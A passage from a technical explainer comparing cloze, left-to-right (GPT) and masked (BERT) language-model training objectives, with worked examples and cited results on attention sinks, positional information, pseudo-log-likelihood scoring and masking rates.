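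The model can favour the right word in three of the cases, but only by making a serious error in the fourth. If all four are equally common, its average loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, which is what it would get by ignoring both answers and giving "and" and "but" a probability of one half each. This bound follows from the margin m, which is the right word's score minus the wrong word's. The loss in each case is at least ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). By the argument above, the four margins add up to zero, so their average is zero. Because the curve ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) bends upwards, the average loss is at least the curve's value at m = 0, which is ln 2.

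Late merging is not always a handicap. If the left and right contexts are independent of each other once the missing word is known, then

p(t | left, right) ∝ p(t) × p(left | t) × p(right | t)

and the logarithm of this product is a left part plus a right part, as the model requires. What late merging misses is any further dependence between the two sides. In the example, once the missing word is known to be "and", Ann's answer determines Bob's.

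The limitation applies to He and Toyoizumi's ELMo. It also applies to a small two-tower transformer in Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models*, which applies a softmax directly to the joined states. It does not apply to context2vec, because Melamud and colleagues put a hidden layer after the join to represent "non-trivial dependencies between the two sides". Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let l and r now stand for the two answers. The expression

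1 − l − r + 2 × max(0, l + r − 1)

is 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they differ. Its last term needs a single hidden unit that takes input from both sides.

Baevski and colleagues' combination layer also removes the limitation, because its attention weights depend on a query built from both sides and the feed-forward network after it can compute expressions like the one above. But the states it combines are still one-sided. When the model predicts "its" in "the bank raised its rates", the forward state at "bank" has no information from "rates", so it may not specify which kind of bank is meant. The combination layer can use both words, but no attention layers follow it that could use the resolved meaning of "bank" to interpret the rest of the sentence. BERT can resolve the meaning in an early layer and use it in all the later ones.

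### Deep cloze prediction in one pass

Several groups tried to let the left and right contexts interact at every layer while still predicting all the tokens at once without [MASK]. Shin and colleagues' Transformer-based Text Autoencoder does this by keeping its keys and values fixed. Its queries can draw on both contexts from the first layer on, so the proof above does not apply.

The autoencoder worked well at small scale. Shin and colleagues compared it with a masked model and a left-to-right model of the same size, all with three layers. To estimate how similar two sentences are, they averaged each model's states over each sentence and compared the averages. These estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.62 for the autoencoder, 0.51 for the masked model and 0.40 for the left-to-right one. The 12-layer BERT reached 0.54, and a plain average of word2vec vectors scored 0.57, higher than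 every model except the autoencoder. The three small models had similar results when they helped a speech recognizer or a translation system choose among candidate sentences. On German-to-English translation, the much larger BERT was clearly better than all of them. These tests don't show whether fixed keys and values become a handicap in a deep network.

*Non-autoregressive Machine Translation with Disentangled Context Transformer* (Kasai, Cross and colleagues, 2020) gives some indication of how much fixing the keys and values lowers accuracy. Its model, DisCo, uses this remedy and predicts every word of a translation from the source sentence and some subset of the other translated words. Cloze prediction is the special case in which the subset always contains all the other words. When both models wrote translations with the same ten-pass procedure, DisCo scored 0.33 to 0.55 points below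 an ordinary masked model on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, in translating English to and from German and Romanian. The training objectives also differed, so fixed keys and values may not be the whole cause. A procedure that only DisCo allows, in which each word is predicted using the words predicted with more confidence, largely closed the gap and needed three to five passes on average.

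Clark and colleagues avoided the leak by changing what the network outputs. Their model, Electric, takes the intact sentence as input and uses ordinary bidirectional attention. At each position it outputs one number, the energy E, which is low if the word there fits its context. The state at "bank" may contain "bank", since the model has to judge the word and not guess it. The cloze probability follows from

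p(xₜ | all other tokens) = exp(−E) / Z

where Z adds up exp(−E) over every word that could stand at that position. Computing Z exactly would take one run of the network per vocabulary entry, which means tens of thousands of runs for a single blank. Electric avoids this in training by learning to distinguish real words from substitutes that the small two-tower model proposes. The method pushes Z towards 1, so exp(−E) can serve as an approximate probability. To save time, training replaces 15% of the words at once, so the context of each word contains some substitutes and the objective is only approximately cloze prediction.

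Electric averaged 84.1 on GLUE's development sets, compared with 82.2 for a BERT of the same size trained on the same text. It can also score a whole sentence in one pass, while BERT needs one pass per word. Clark and colleagues used these scores to choose among 100 candidate transcripts from a speech recognizer. They also included a full-sized two-tower model with late merging in the comparison.

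| Model used to choose | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.26% | 20.37% |
| GPT-2, left to right | 5.64% | 17.60% |
| Two towers, merged at the softmax | 5.32% | 17.25% |
| Electric | 5.18% | 16.93% |

The three language models were trained on similar web text. Late merging kept most of the benefit of two-sided context, which suggests that cases like "and" and "but" are a small part of what this task requires. Electric's lead may also come partly from its different training method.

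### Cloze prediction since 2020

No prominent language model in use in 2026 appears to train on cloze prediction alone. One likely reason is that masked prediction gives deep two-sided context with an unmodified transformer, while a cloze model needs two towers, restricted attention or an output that is not a full distribution. Cloze probabilities are also awkward to use for generating text, because generation usually starts without any words on the right.

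*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) does address text generation, using a closely related method. It trains a forward encoder on the beginning of a text and a backward encoder on its ending, with a gap of any length in between. From the two encoders' joined states, one output predicts the first missing token and another predicts the last. If the beginning is "the" and the ending is "rates", the targets are "bank" and "its". When only one token is missing, both outputs predict it from all the surrounding text, which is cloze prediction.

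Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one point. The input lists all the links and names a goal, and the model must write the path to it. A left-to-right transformer learned to follow a path but chose the path at random. The Belief State Transformer solved all three sizes of the puzzle, even though it was given no ending when it wrote its answer. Removing either the backward encoder or the loss on the last missing token reduced it to guessing.

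The experiments were small, and training on every combination of beginning and ending was slow. On a collection of short children's stories, the original model trained at about a fifteenth of the speed of a standard GPT and was worse at predicting the next token, with a loss of 1.013 against 0.929. A revised version used only 2% of the combinations and put 90% of the weight on ordinary left-to-right prediction. It matched GPT with a loss of 0.926, but trained at about a quarter of the speed.

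## Auto-regressive prediction in GPT

GPT predicts each token only from the tokens before it. This makes it possible to calculate the exact probability of a whole text and to generate text with little compute, but it also means that no hidden state can depend on later tokens.

### One training pass

The chain rule splits the probability of a text into one factor per token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

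This holds for every distribution over texts, so predicting one token at a time rules out none of them. It would also hold for any other order of the tokens, but GPT uses reading order. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the loss:

L(auto-regressive) = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

To train on "the bank raised its rates", a program feeds the network a start symbol followed by the first four words. The target at each position is the next word. The probabilities in this table are invented.

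| Last token read | Words behind the prediction | Target | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start symbol | none | the | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | the | bank | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| bank | the bank | raised | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| raised | the bank raised | its | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| its | the bank raised its | rates | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The network computes all five rows in one pass. The input contains "raised", but the causal mask keeps it out of the state at "bank", which has to predict that word. If the text read "the bank raised interest rates", only the last two rows would change. Without the mask, the program would have to run the network separately on each of the five beginnings.

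During training, the input contains the correct words, whatever the network predicted. If the network gives "first" the highest probability after "the", the next row still starts from "the bank". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard practice, known as teacher forcing. No position's input depends on the network's predictions, so a chip can process all positions in parallel.

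Many training runs don't score the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes joining all documents end to end and cutting the result into chunks of equal length. A chunk can start in the middle of a document, and the model has no earlier tokens from which to predict the chunk's first token, so the loss starts at the second token.

### An exact probability for the whole text

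The five probabilities in the table multiply to 0.00000001, or one in 100 million, which is the probability the model gives to the text. The five losses add up to 18.4, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Such products form a proper distribution. The probabilities of five-token texts that share their first four tokens differ only in the last factor, and the softmax makes the last factors add up to 1. The probabilities of these texts therefore add up to the probability of their first four tokens. Summing over the fourth token in the same way, then the third, and so on, gives a total of 1. The argument fails for a product of cloze probabilities, because the last token also appears in the context of all the other factors.

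The calculation is exact, but the model's estimate of how often people write the text can still be badly wrong. The calculation also gives the probability of only one sequence of tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary often allows several ways to split the same string, and the string's probability is the sum over all of them.

### Generating text from stored states

To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's last prediction, appends it to the input and repeats. By the chain rule, this produces each text with the probability that the model gives it.

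Suppose the text so far is "the bank" and the program samples "raised" as the next word. The states at "the" and "bank" cannot depend on the new word, so they stay the same at every layer. The program can store their keys and values in a key-value cache and compute only the new position. Generating 1,000 tokens this way takes 1,000 position updates, while recomputing the whole text at each step would take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or 500,500.

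Even with this saving, the model must compare each new query with every stored key, and the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. A network with bidirectional attention cannot reuse its states this way, because appending "raised" would change the state at "bank" and, in turn, every state that draws on it.

### Two uses of the same state

GPT predicts "raised" from the top state at "bank". The lower states at "bank" also supply keys and values to "raised", "its" and every later position. Since the prediction of "rates" depends on these keys and values, the loss on "rates" also changes how the network processes "bank". Training could therefore lead the network to compute something at "bank" that doesn't help predict "raised" but helps predict later words.

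*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests two explanations for why hidden states contain information that helps predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features for later use even if they don't help predict the next token. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. To separate the two, Wu et al. trained "myopic" networks, in which later positions can still read earlier states, but the loss at a later position doesn't affect how the network learns to compute those states. The myopia gap is how much higher the loss is than with ordinary training.

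Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At every position n, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch. When the switch is off, the target is simply xₙ. When it is on, which happens with probability p, the target is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A network can compute each sine when its number arrives, or compute all ten at once when the switch is on. If the switch is on with probability p = 0.01, the chance that a given sine is never needed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary network still computed the sines in advance, since a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the frozen states, could recover sin(10xₙ) from the first layer at position n. The network's loss, scaled by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always predicting zero.

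The result was different for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 64-token sequences.

| Network | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading earlier states from the frozen ordinary network | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary network and by 1.93 in the myopic one. About 94% of the benefit therefore remains when no state is trained to help later ones, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of it at this size. The third row shows that preparing for later positions raises the ordinary network's loss at the current position by only 0.02.

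Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size. They started these runs from normally trained models, so part of the gap may exist because the models had not fully adjusted to the myopic rule. Sequences of 64 tokens also leave few later tokens to prepare for. Even the largest Pythia model tested is small by 2026 standards, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence about current models.

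Later work suggests that how much a model prepares for later tokens depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation on a prompt shares with the states at later generated tokens. The shared information fell off after the first few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high much further ahead in path-finding puzzles.

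Finding future information in a state does not show that the network planned. A state at "raised" that contains "the bank raised" lets a probe predict "rates" two words early, even if the network did no computation to prepare for that word. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore asks for a second kind of evidence, activation patching. Researchers replace part of a state with values from another run and check whether the later output changes. The paper cites 2025 work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found evidence of a planning site moving to the line break.

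### What the state at "bank" cannot contain

The state at "bank" is the same at every layer in "the bank raised its rates" and "the bank was steep and muddy", because it depends only on "the bank". It can represent both senses and how likely each is after those words, but it cannot show which one the writer meant. The state at "raised" is the first to contain evidence that "bank" means a lender.

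The garden-path sentence "the old man the boats" is a harder case. Readers usually take "the old man" as a noun phrase and get stuck at the second "the". Here "the old" means old people, and "man" is a verb meaning to operate. The evidence for this reading is the second "the", which a causal model processes only after it has computed the hidden state at "man".

| Text so far | Continuation in which "man" is a noun | Continuation in which "man" is a verb |
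|---|---|---|
| the old man | … slept. | … the boats. |
| the old man the | … sailors rescued slept. | … boats. |
| the old man the boats | … carried was seasick. | a full stop |

The sentences "the old man the boats." and "the old man the boats carried was seasick." share their first five words, so GPT's states at those words are identical in both. A classifier that uses only the state at "man" to label it as a noun or a verb must give the same label in both sentences, so it will be wrong in one. More layers or more training cannot change that. In a bidirectional network, the state at "man" can also depend on later words such as "carried", so it can differ between the two sentences.

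The model can still interpret the sentence correctly. The state at the full stop can attend to all five words and represent the verb reading. The states of a follow-up question, such as "who operates the boats?", can attend to both the full stop and the words. The limitation matters most when someone uses GPT's state at a word as a description of that word. How much of this limitation appears at each layer of a trained network has to be measured separately.

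### Reading the text a second time

A simple remedy is to give the model the text twice. In "the bank raised its rates. the bank raised its rates.", the second "bank" comes after the first "rates", so its state can reflect that "bank" means a lender. Similarly, in a repeated garden-path sentence, the second "man" can use the state at the first full stop.

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) used this to compute sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. They prompt the model to rewrite a sentence and include the sentence twice, first as the original and then as the rewritten version. They average the top-layer states over the second copy only and call the result an echo embedding.

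To check that information moves from the end of a sentence to its beginning, they had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with the same first half: an original, a paraphrase and a sentence with a different meaning. When the model reads each sentence once, the states over the first half are identical in all three. In the second copy, however, the average of the states over the first half alone was typically closer to the original's for the paraphrase than for the sentence with a different meaning.

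Without fine-tuning, echo embeddings from Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, scored nearly 10 points higher than ordinary averages on a set of standard embedding tests. After fine-tuning, the advantage shrank to about 0.7 points. The last state has access to the whole sentence, so it could serve as the embedding without repetition. However, Springer and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, this embedding performed poorly after they appended one random token to each sentence, while averaged echo embeddings still performed well.

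Repetition makes the input about twice as long. It also cannot improve the estimate of a text's probability, because the model can predict the second copy by copying the first. Restating a sentence works on the same principle as repeating it. If the model writes "old people operate the boats", every later state can attend to the correct reading in plain words.

### Word order from the mask alone

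Transformers normally get word order from position vectors. But a causal mask makes a different number of tokens visible at each position, which is enough for the model to infer a token's position without those vectors.

Suppose one layer attends equally to all visible positions, and the start symbol's value vector has a 1 in an entry where every other token's has a 0. The average in that entry at position i is then 1/i.

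| Position | 1 (start symbol) | 2 (the) | 3 (bank) | 4 (raised) | 5 (its) | 6 (rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the start symbol | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Later layers can compute the position from this number. With bidirectional attention, the start symbol would have a weight of 1/6 at every position, so the entry would indicate only the length of the text.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without position vectors. The causal networks had 1.3 billion parameters.

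| Objective | Perplexity with learned position vectors | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-regressive | 13.05 | 13.10 |
| Masked | 4.06 | 147.18 |

The causal network uses word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the words before a target, the network's loss rose from about 4 to about 11. A probe could also predict each token's position from its state. Within four layers, the states contained more position information than those of a network that uses ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. By the middle layer, the probe was about as accurate as it was for a network with learned position vectors. Its predictions became less precise further into the text. The 1/i scheme would also have this effect, because the weight changes by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3 but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101.

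This match doesn't prove that trained networks use the scheme. Haviv and colleagues only conjecture that causal attention lets a network estimate how many tokens precede each position. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found position information even in a causal transformer with random, untrained parameters. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes this information to the similarity of vectors at nearby positions. Attention spread evenly over the current and earlier tokens would produce such similarity without any start symbol, because the averages at positions 100 and 101 share 100 tokens.

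### Why so much attention goes to the first token

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which calculate attention separately with their own queries, keys and values. In causal models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, even when it is only a start symbol. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

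A sink lets a head add almost nothing to the state when no token is relevant. The head's softmax weights must still add up to 1, but it can put most of that weight on a token with a very small value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start symbol, which has the smallest value vector in their example.

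The causal mask makes the first token convenient for this purpose because every later position can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same start symbol, that symbol's state is always the same and heads can learn to find it reliably.

Experiments that change the attention calculation support this account. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink (an average weight above 0.3) fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Sun and colleagues kept the softmax but added a gate that can scale down a head's output depending on the current state. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the share fell from 46% to 4.5%, and perplexity hardly changed. Sinks are therefore useful in a standard transformer but not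 necessary for good prediction.

Researchers disagree about what heads gain by doing nothing. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep network from mixing the states so often that they all become alike. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, the change spread much more widely through the states if the start symbol was missing. If they are right, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and they found this in small models trained on different lengths. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words when distant ones are irrelevant. When they removed the first 1,023 positions from the loss, so that the model trained only on predictions with a long context, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long contexts themselves make sinks necessary.

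The causal mask explains where sinks form better than why they exist. When Gu and colleagues let the first five tokens attend to one another, the sink could form on any of the five. BERT also has sinks, although it has no causal mask. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BERT's sinks fall mainly on punctuation and on the special markers at the start of the text and between its parts. *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that sinks were weaker and moved between steps in bidirectional models that generate text by filling in masks step by step.

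Even in causal models, position only partly explains which token becomes an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) inserted an end-of-text token at various positions, and in standard models that token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of the tests.

Sinks also complicate the reuse of stored states. A program can save memory by discarding the oldest keys and values as the text grows. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), perplexity rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens are gone, and keeping four of them in memory returns it to its earlier level.

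## Masked prediction in BERT

Masking lets BERT predict a missing word from the words on both sides of it, which GPT cannot do. But BERT has to work from corrupted text, and it makes far fewer predictions than GPT in each training pass.

### Choosing and hiding the targets

BERT's training procedure randomly selects 15% of the tokens in each sequence as prediction targets. A sequence of 512 tokens, the longest used in training, has about 77 targets. The procedure replaces most targets with [MASK], swaps some for a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged.

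| Treatment of the token | Number out of 512 | What the input shows at "bank" | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, replaced with [MASK] (80% of targets) | 61 | [MASK] | yes |
| Target, replaced with a random token (10%) | 8 | a wrong word such as "apple" | yes |
| Target, left unchanged (10%) | 8 | "bank", the answer itself | yes |
| Not a target | 435 | "bank" | no |

In every row, the state at "bank" also receives the rest of the damaged text from both sides. With M for the set of targets and x̃ for the damaged text, the loss is

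L(masked) = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

One pass computes all 77 terms. To save computation, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, with about 19 targets each, for the first 90% of the training steps.

BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. Devlin and colleagues found that this second task helped, but later work found that it hurt performance, so *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) left it out.

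BERT deliberately leaves some target words unchanged, so the model can see the word it has to predict. [MASK] never appears when someone applies BERT to a real text, and if every target were a [MASK], no prediction would use the top-layer state at an ordinary word, so that state would get no training. Devlin and colleagues left some targets unchanged to bias that state towards the word actually present. Replacing other targets with random tokens stops the network from simply copying. The input doesn't show which ordinary words are targets or which of them are wrong, so the network has to compute a contextual state for all of them.

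A short calculation shows what the ideal prediction is at a target that shows an ordinary word. The word is correct half of the time and random the other half. Let p be the probability that the context alone gives to the word shown, and suppose the program draws random tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 30,000. The probability that the word shown is the original is then approximately

p / (p + 1/30,000)

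If the context gives "bank" a probability of 0.05, the probability that a visible "bank" is the original word is 0.9993, and the loss is only 0.0007. If the context gives "apple" a probability of one in a million, the probability that a visible "apple" is the original is 0.03, so the network should predict another word. Wettig and colleagues likewise report a very small loss on unchanged targets. The loss is slightly higher on random tokens than on [MASK], since the network must first detect that the word is wrong.

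### Many damaged contexts instead of one intact one

Cloze prediction always predicts "bank" from "the … raised its rates", while masked prediction can use any subset of those four words, depending on which other tokens the program happens to hide. This gives 16 possible contexts for "bank" and 80 prediction tasks for the whole five-word sentence, compared with five tasks each for cloze and auto-regressive prediction. GPT's context for "bank", the single word "the", is one of the 16.

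Because the rate is fixed at 15%, some of these tasks are far more common than others. In a sequence of 512 tokens, about 69 positions hold a [MASK] or a random token. About a quarter of targets are next to such a position, and a text with only one word missing almost never occurs.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim show that, with perfect training, the network would give the correct probability of each hidden token given the visible ones, for any set of hidden positions. Cloze prediction is the case with one hidden position. BERT can make cloze predictions, but for long texts it has to generalize from training examples with dozens of hidden tokens.

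Theoretical work sometimes replaces masked prediction with the simpler cloze task. *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (Wibisono and Wang, 2023) assumes that every sentence produces one training example per position, with only that position masked. The paper adds that its results extend to other ways of masking.

### Scoring a sentence one token at a time

BERT can give every word its cloze probability, but it needs a separate pass for each word, with only that word masked. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, add up the logarithms of these probabilities and call the sum the pseudo-log-likelihood:

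PLL = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all other tokens)

The perplexity computed from this sum is called the pseudo-perplexity. Neither number measures how probable the sentence is. Salazar and colleagues illustrate the difference by scoring "San Francisco" with GPT-2 and with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on about nine times as much text.

| Model | Log-probability of "San" | Log-probability of "Francisco" | Sum |
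|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −7.749, with no context | −0.944, after "San" | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa | −0.006, before "Francisco" | −1.000, after "San" | −1.006 |

The models assign nearly the same probability to "Francisco". They differ on "San", which rarely begins a text but is almost certain before "Francisco". The exponential of RoBERTa's sum is 0.37, which is far too high to be the probability that a text reads "San Francisco". The score instead measures how well the words fit one another.

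This is useful for judging grammar, where a rare name should not lower a sentence's score. Salazar and colleagues tested the models on 67,000 pairs of sentences, with only one acceptable sentence in each pair. GPT-2 gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 82.6% of pairs, the larger BERT in 84.8% and the larger RoBERTa in 86.5%. People chose it in 88.6%. BERT had less than half as much training text as GPT-2, so the amount of text does not explain its higher accuracy.

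In one pair, GPT-2 preferred "has" to "have" after "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill", while BERT correctly preferred "have". In a pseudo-log-likelihood, a wrong "has" lowers the score of "pamphlets" as well as its own, because the model predicts each word with the other one visible. But the masked models did worse than GPT-2 on quantifiers such as "every" and "most".

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the score is too high for rare words outside the tokenizer's vocabulary. If a tokenizer splits "Churchill" into "Church" and "ill", each piece is easy to predict while the other is visible. They proposed also masking the pieces to the right of the target within the same word, so that the model predicts "Church" without seeing "ill", and "ill" with "Church" visible. By the chain rule, the product of the two probabilities is the probability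 of the whole word given the rest of the sentence, except that the number of masks reveals how many pieces the word has. This version worked better than the original score and better than masking all of the word's pieces every time.

Salazar and colleagues also tried scoring a sentence in one pass instead of repeated passes. They used an adapted BERT to choose among 100 candidate transcripts of clear speech.

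| Way of scoring the candidates | Word errors |
|---|---|
| No language model | 7.17% |
| One masked copy per token | 4.37% |
| Intact sentence, one pass | 5.79% |
| Intact sentence, after fine-tuning BERT to output the pseudo-log-likelihood | 4.61% |

If BERT simply copied each visible word, scoring the intact sentence should fail completely. It partly works, which Salazar and colleagues attribute to the 20% of targets that training does not replace with [MASK]. The formula above also suggests why it works less well than masking. BERT gives a visible word a probability close to 1 unless the word's probability given the context alone is below about 1 in 30,000, so the score drops for glaring errors but barely differs between a likely word and a merely possible one.

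### Filling two blanks at once

When a text has several masks, BERT gives each position its own probabilities, and multiplying them treats the missing words as independent. Suppose the input is "[MASK] [MASK] is a city", and the only possible answers are "New York" and "San Francisco", each with probability one half. The correct prediction for the first mask is "New" or "San" with equal probability, and for the second "York" or "Francisco" with equal probability. Multiplying these gives "New Francisco" a probability of one quarter, even though it is not a possible answer.

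| | York | Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| San | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose two blanks are equally likely to hold "New York" or "San Francisco". A program that fills them separately writes "New Francisco" a quarter of the time and "San York" another quarter. More training cannot help, because the predicted probabilities for each blank are already correct. Their combined loss is 2 ln 2, or 1.39, while a model that chose the pair together could reach ln 2, or 0.69. Filling the blanks one at a time solves the problem, because once the first blank is filled with "New", a second pass gives "York" a probability of 1.

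Torroba Hennigen and Kim do not consider the independence assumption a serious limitation for learning good hidden states. It matters when BERT has to produce or score several words together, but it explains only part of BERT's difficulty with adjacent missing words. On news summaries, the larger BERT had lower perplexity than the smaller one when a single word was missing (3.9 against 4.9), but much higher perplexity when two adjacent words were missing (104 against 39). Both models treat the two words as independent, so the larger one must be estimating their individual probabilities less well.

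A model that predicts all the words of a translation independently can repeat words. *Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad et al., 2019) trained a transformer to fill in any number of masked words in a translation, given the source sentence. To translate, the model starts with every word masked and fills all the blanks at once. It then masks the words with the lowest probabilities and predicts them again with the others visible, masking fewer words each time. One first attempt contained "French combat completed completed on 20 November", probably because several valid translations put "completed" in different places. The next pass changed this to "French combat troops was completed on 20 November".

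| Passes | Repeated tokens, English to German | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.72% | 18.05 |
| 2 | 5.40% | 22.91 |
| 3 | 2.03% | 24.99 |
| 5 | 0.72% | 26.30 |

After ten passes the score was 27.03, compared with 27.74 for a left-to-right transformer of the same size. But the masked model had the advantage of training on translations written by another model, which are probably more uniform than human ones and so leave fewer alternative translations to mix up. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained it on the original translations, its score fell to 10.64 after one pass and 24.61 after ten. Masked diffusion models also generate text over several passes.

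### Predictions that contradict each other

Another problem with filling blanks one at a time is that the result can depend on the order. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a small example with texts of two words, each "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" probability 0.9 as the second word, and probability 0.9 as the first word if the second is "yes". Filling in the second word first then gives "yes yes" probability 0.81. Suppose the model also gives "yes" probability 0.1 as the first word, and probability 0.1 as the second word if the first is "yes". Filling in the first word first then gives "yes yes" probability 0.01. No distribution over texts fits all four predictions, but BERT's design doesn't prevent a network from making them.

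Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain this by counting. The four possible texts have probabilities that add up to 1, so three numbers determine the distribution. An auto-regressive model gives exactly three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. Its predictions therefore always fit a single distribution, even before any training. A masked model gives four numbers with single masks, one for each word given each value of the other, and more with both words masked. For a text of n tokens and a large vocabulary, single-mask predictions contain nearly n times as many numbers as it takes to determine a distribution.

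To measure the contradictions in RoBERTa, Young and colleagues used groups of four phrases such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". "White dogs" can become "Brown cats" one word at a time, through either "Brown dogs" or "White cats". In a consistent model, multiplying the odds along either route gives the same result, so any seven of the eight probabilities determine the eighth. Across 7,431 groups, the eighth probability calculated this way differed from RoBERTa's own by a factor of about 2.3 for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. Young and colleagues call their way of collecting phrases "somewhat unprincipled", and other phrases might give a different factor.

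The contradictions also affect answers. Young and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to fill in masked stretches of text. Two ways of masking the same question led to different answers 14% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probability across several mask patterns often improved accuracy.

Making the predictions consistent sometimes improves them. Torroba Hennigen and Kim masked random pairs of words and replaced the smaller BERT's single-mask predictions with the nearest consistent ones. This lowered the perplexity of one word given the other from 11.2 to 10.8 on sentences from an entailment dataset, but raised it from 4.9 to 5.0 on news summaries.

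As in the two-bit example, predictions can be fully consistent and still be wrong about how common each kind of text is. Cai and Shi (2026) call this mode blindness in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* and illustrate it with code and prose. Suppose the training texts are half code and half prose, and a model describes each kind perfectly but puts the share of code at 90%. With every token masked, its loss is 0.51 above the minimum. If the visible tokens reveal the kind of text with 99.9% certainty, the excess is only 0.0035, because the overall shares then barely affect the model's predictions.

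Cai and Shi prove that the excess loss is larger when the visible tokens leave more uncertainty about the kind of text. If training always leaves many tokens visible, and these identify the kind of text, a large error in the shares of each kind can have an exponentially small effect on the loss. This probably applies to BERT, which leaves about 85% of each text visible. Masking nearly everything some of the time corrects the shares. Cai and Shi checked the theory with exact calculations and controlled optimization, so the size of such errors in trained language models is still unknown.

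### How many tokens to mask

In training, GPT predicts nearly every token in a sequence, while BERT predicts 77 out of 512. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for about 40 passes over its text, so each token was a target only about six times on average. They found that masked prediction converged slightly more slowly than left-to-right prediction, but led to higher accuracy after fine-tuning almost from the start of pre-training.

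A higher masking rate gives more predictions per pass but leaves less context for each prediction. Wettig and colleagues separated the two effects. They scored fewer tokens than they masked by leaving some masked tokens out of the loss, and scored more by masking different tokens in several copies of each text.

| Tokens masked in each copy | Tokens scored in total | MultiNLI accuracy | Matching questions to answers (QNLI) |
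|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 | 92.0 |
| 10% | 40% | 86.3 | 92.3 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 | 92.2 |

Predicting more tokens helped, as did corrupting less of the context. The method in the last row is closest to cloze prediction, but it needs eight copies of every text, and some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

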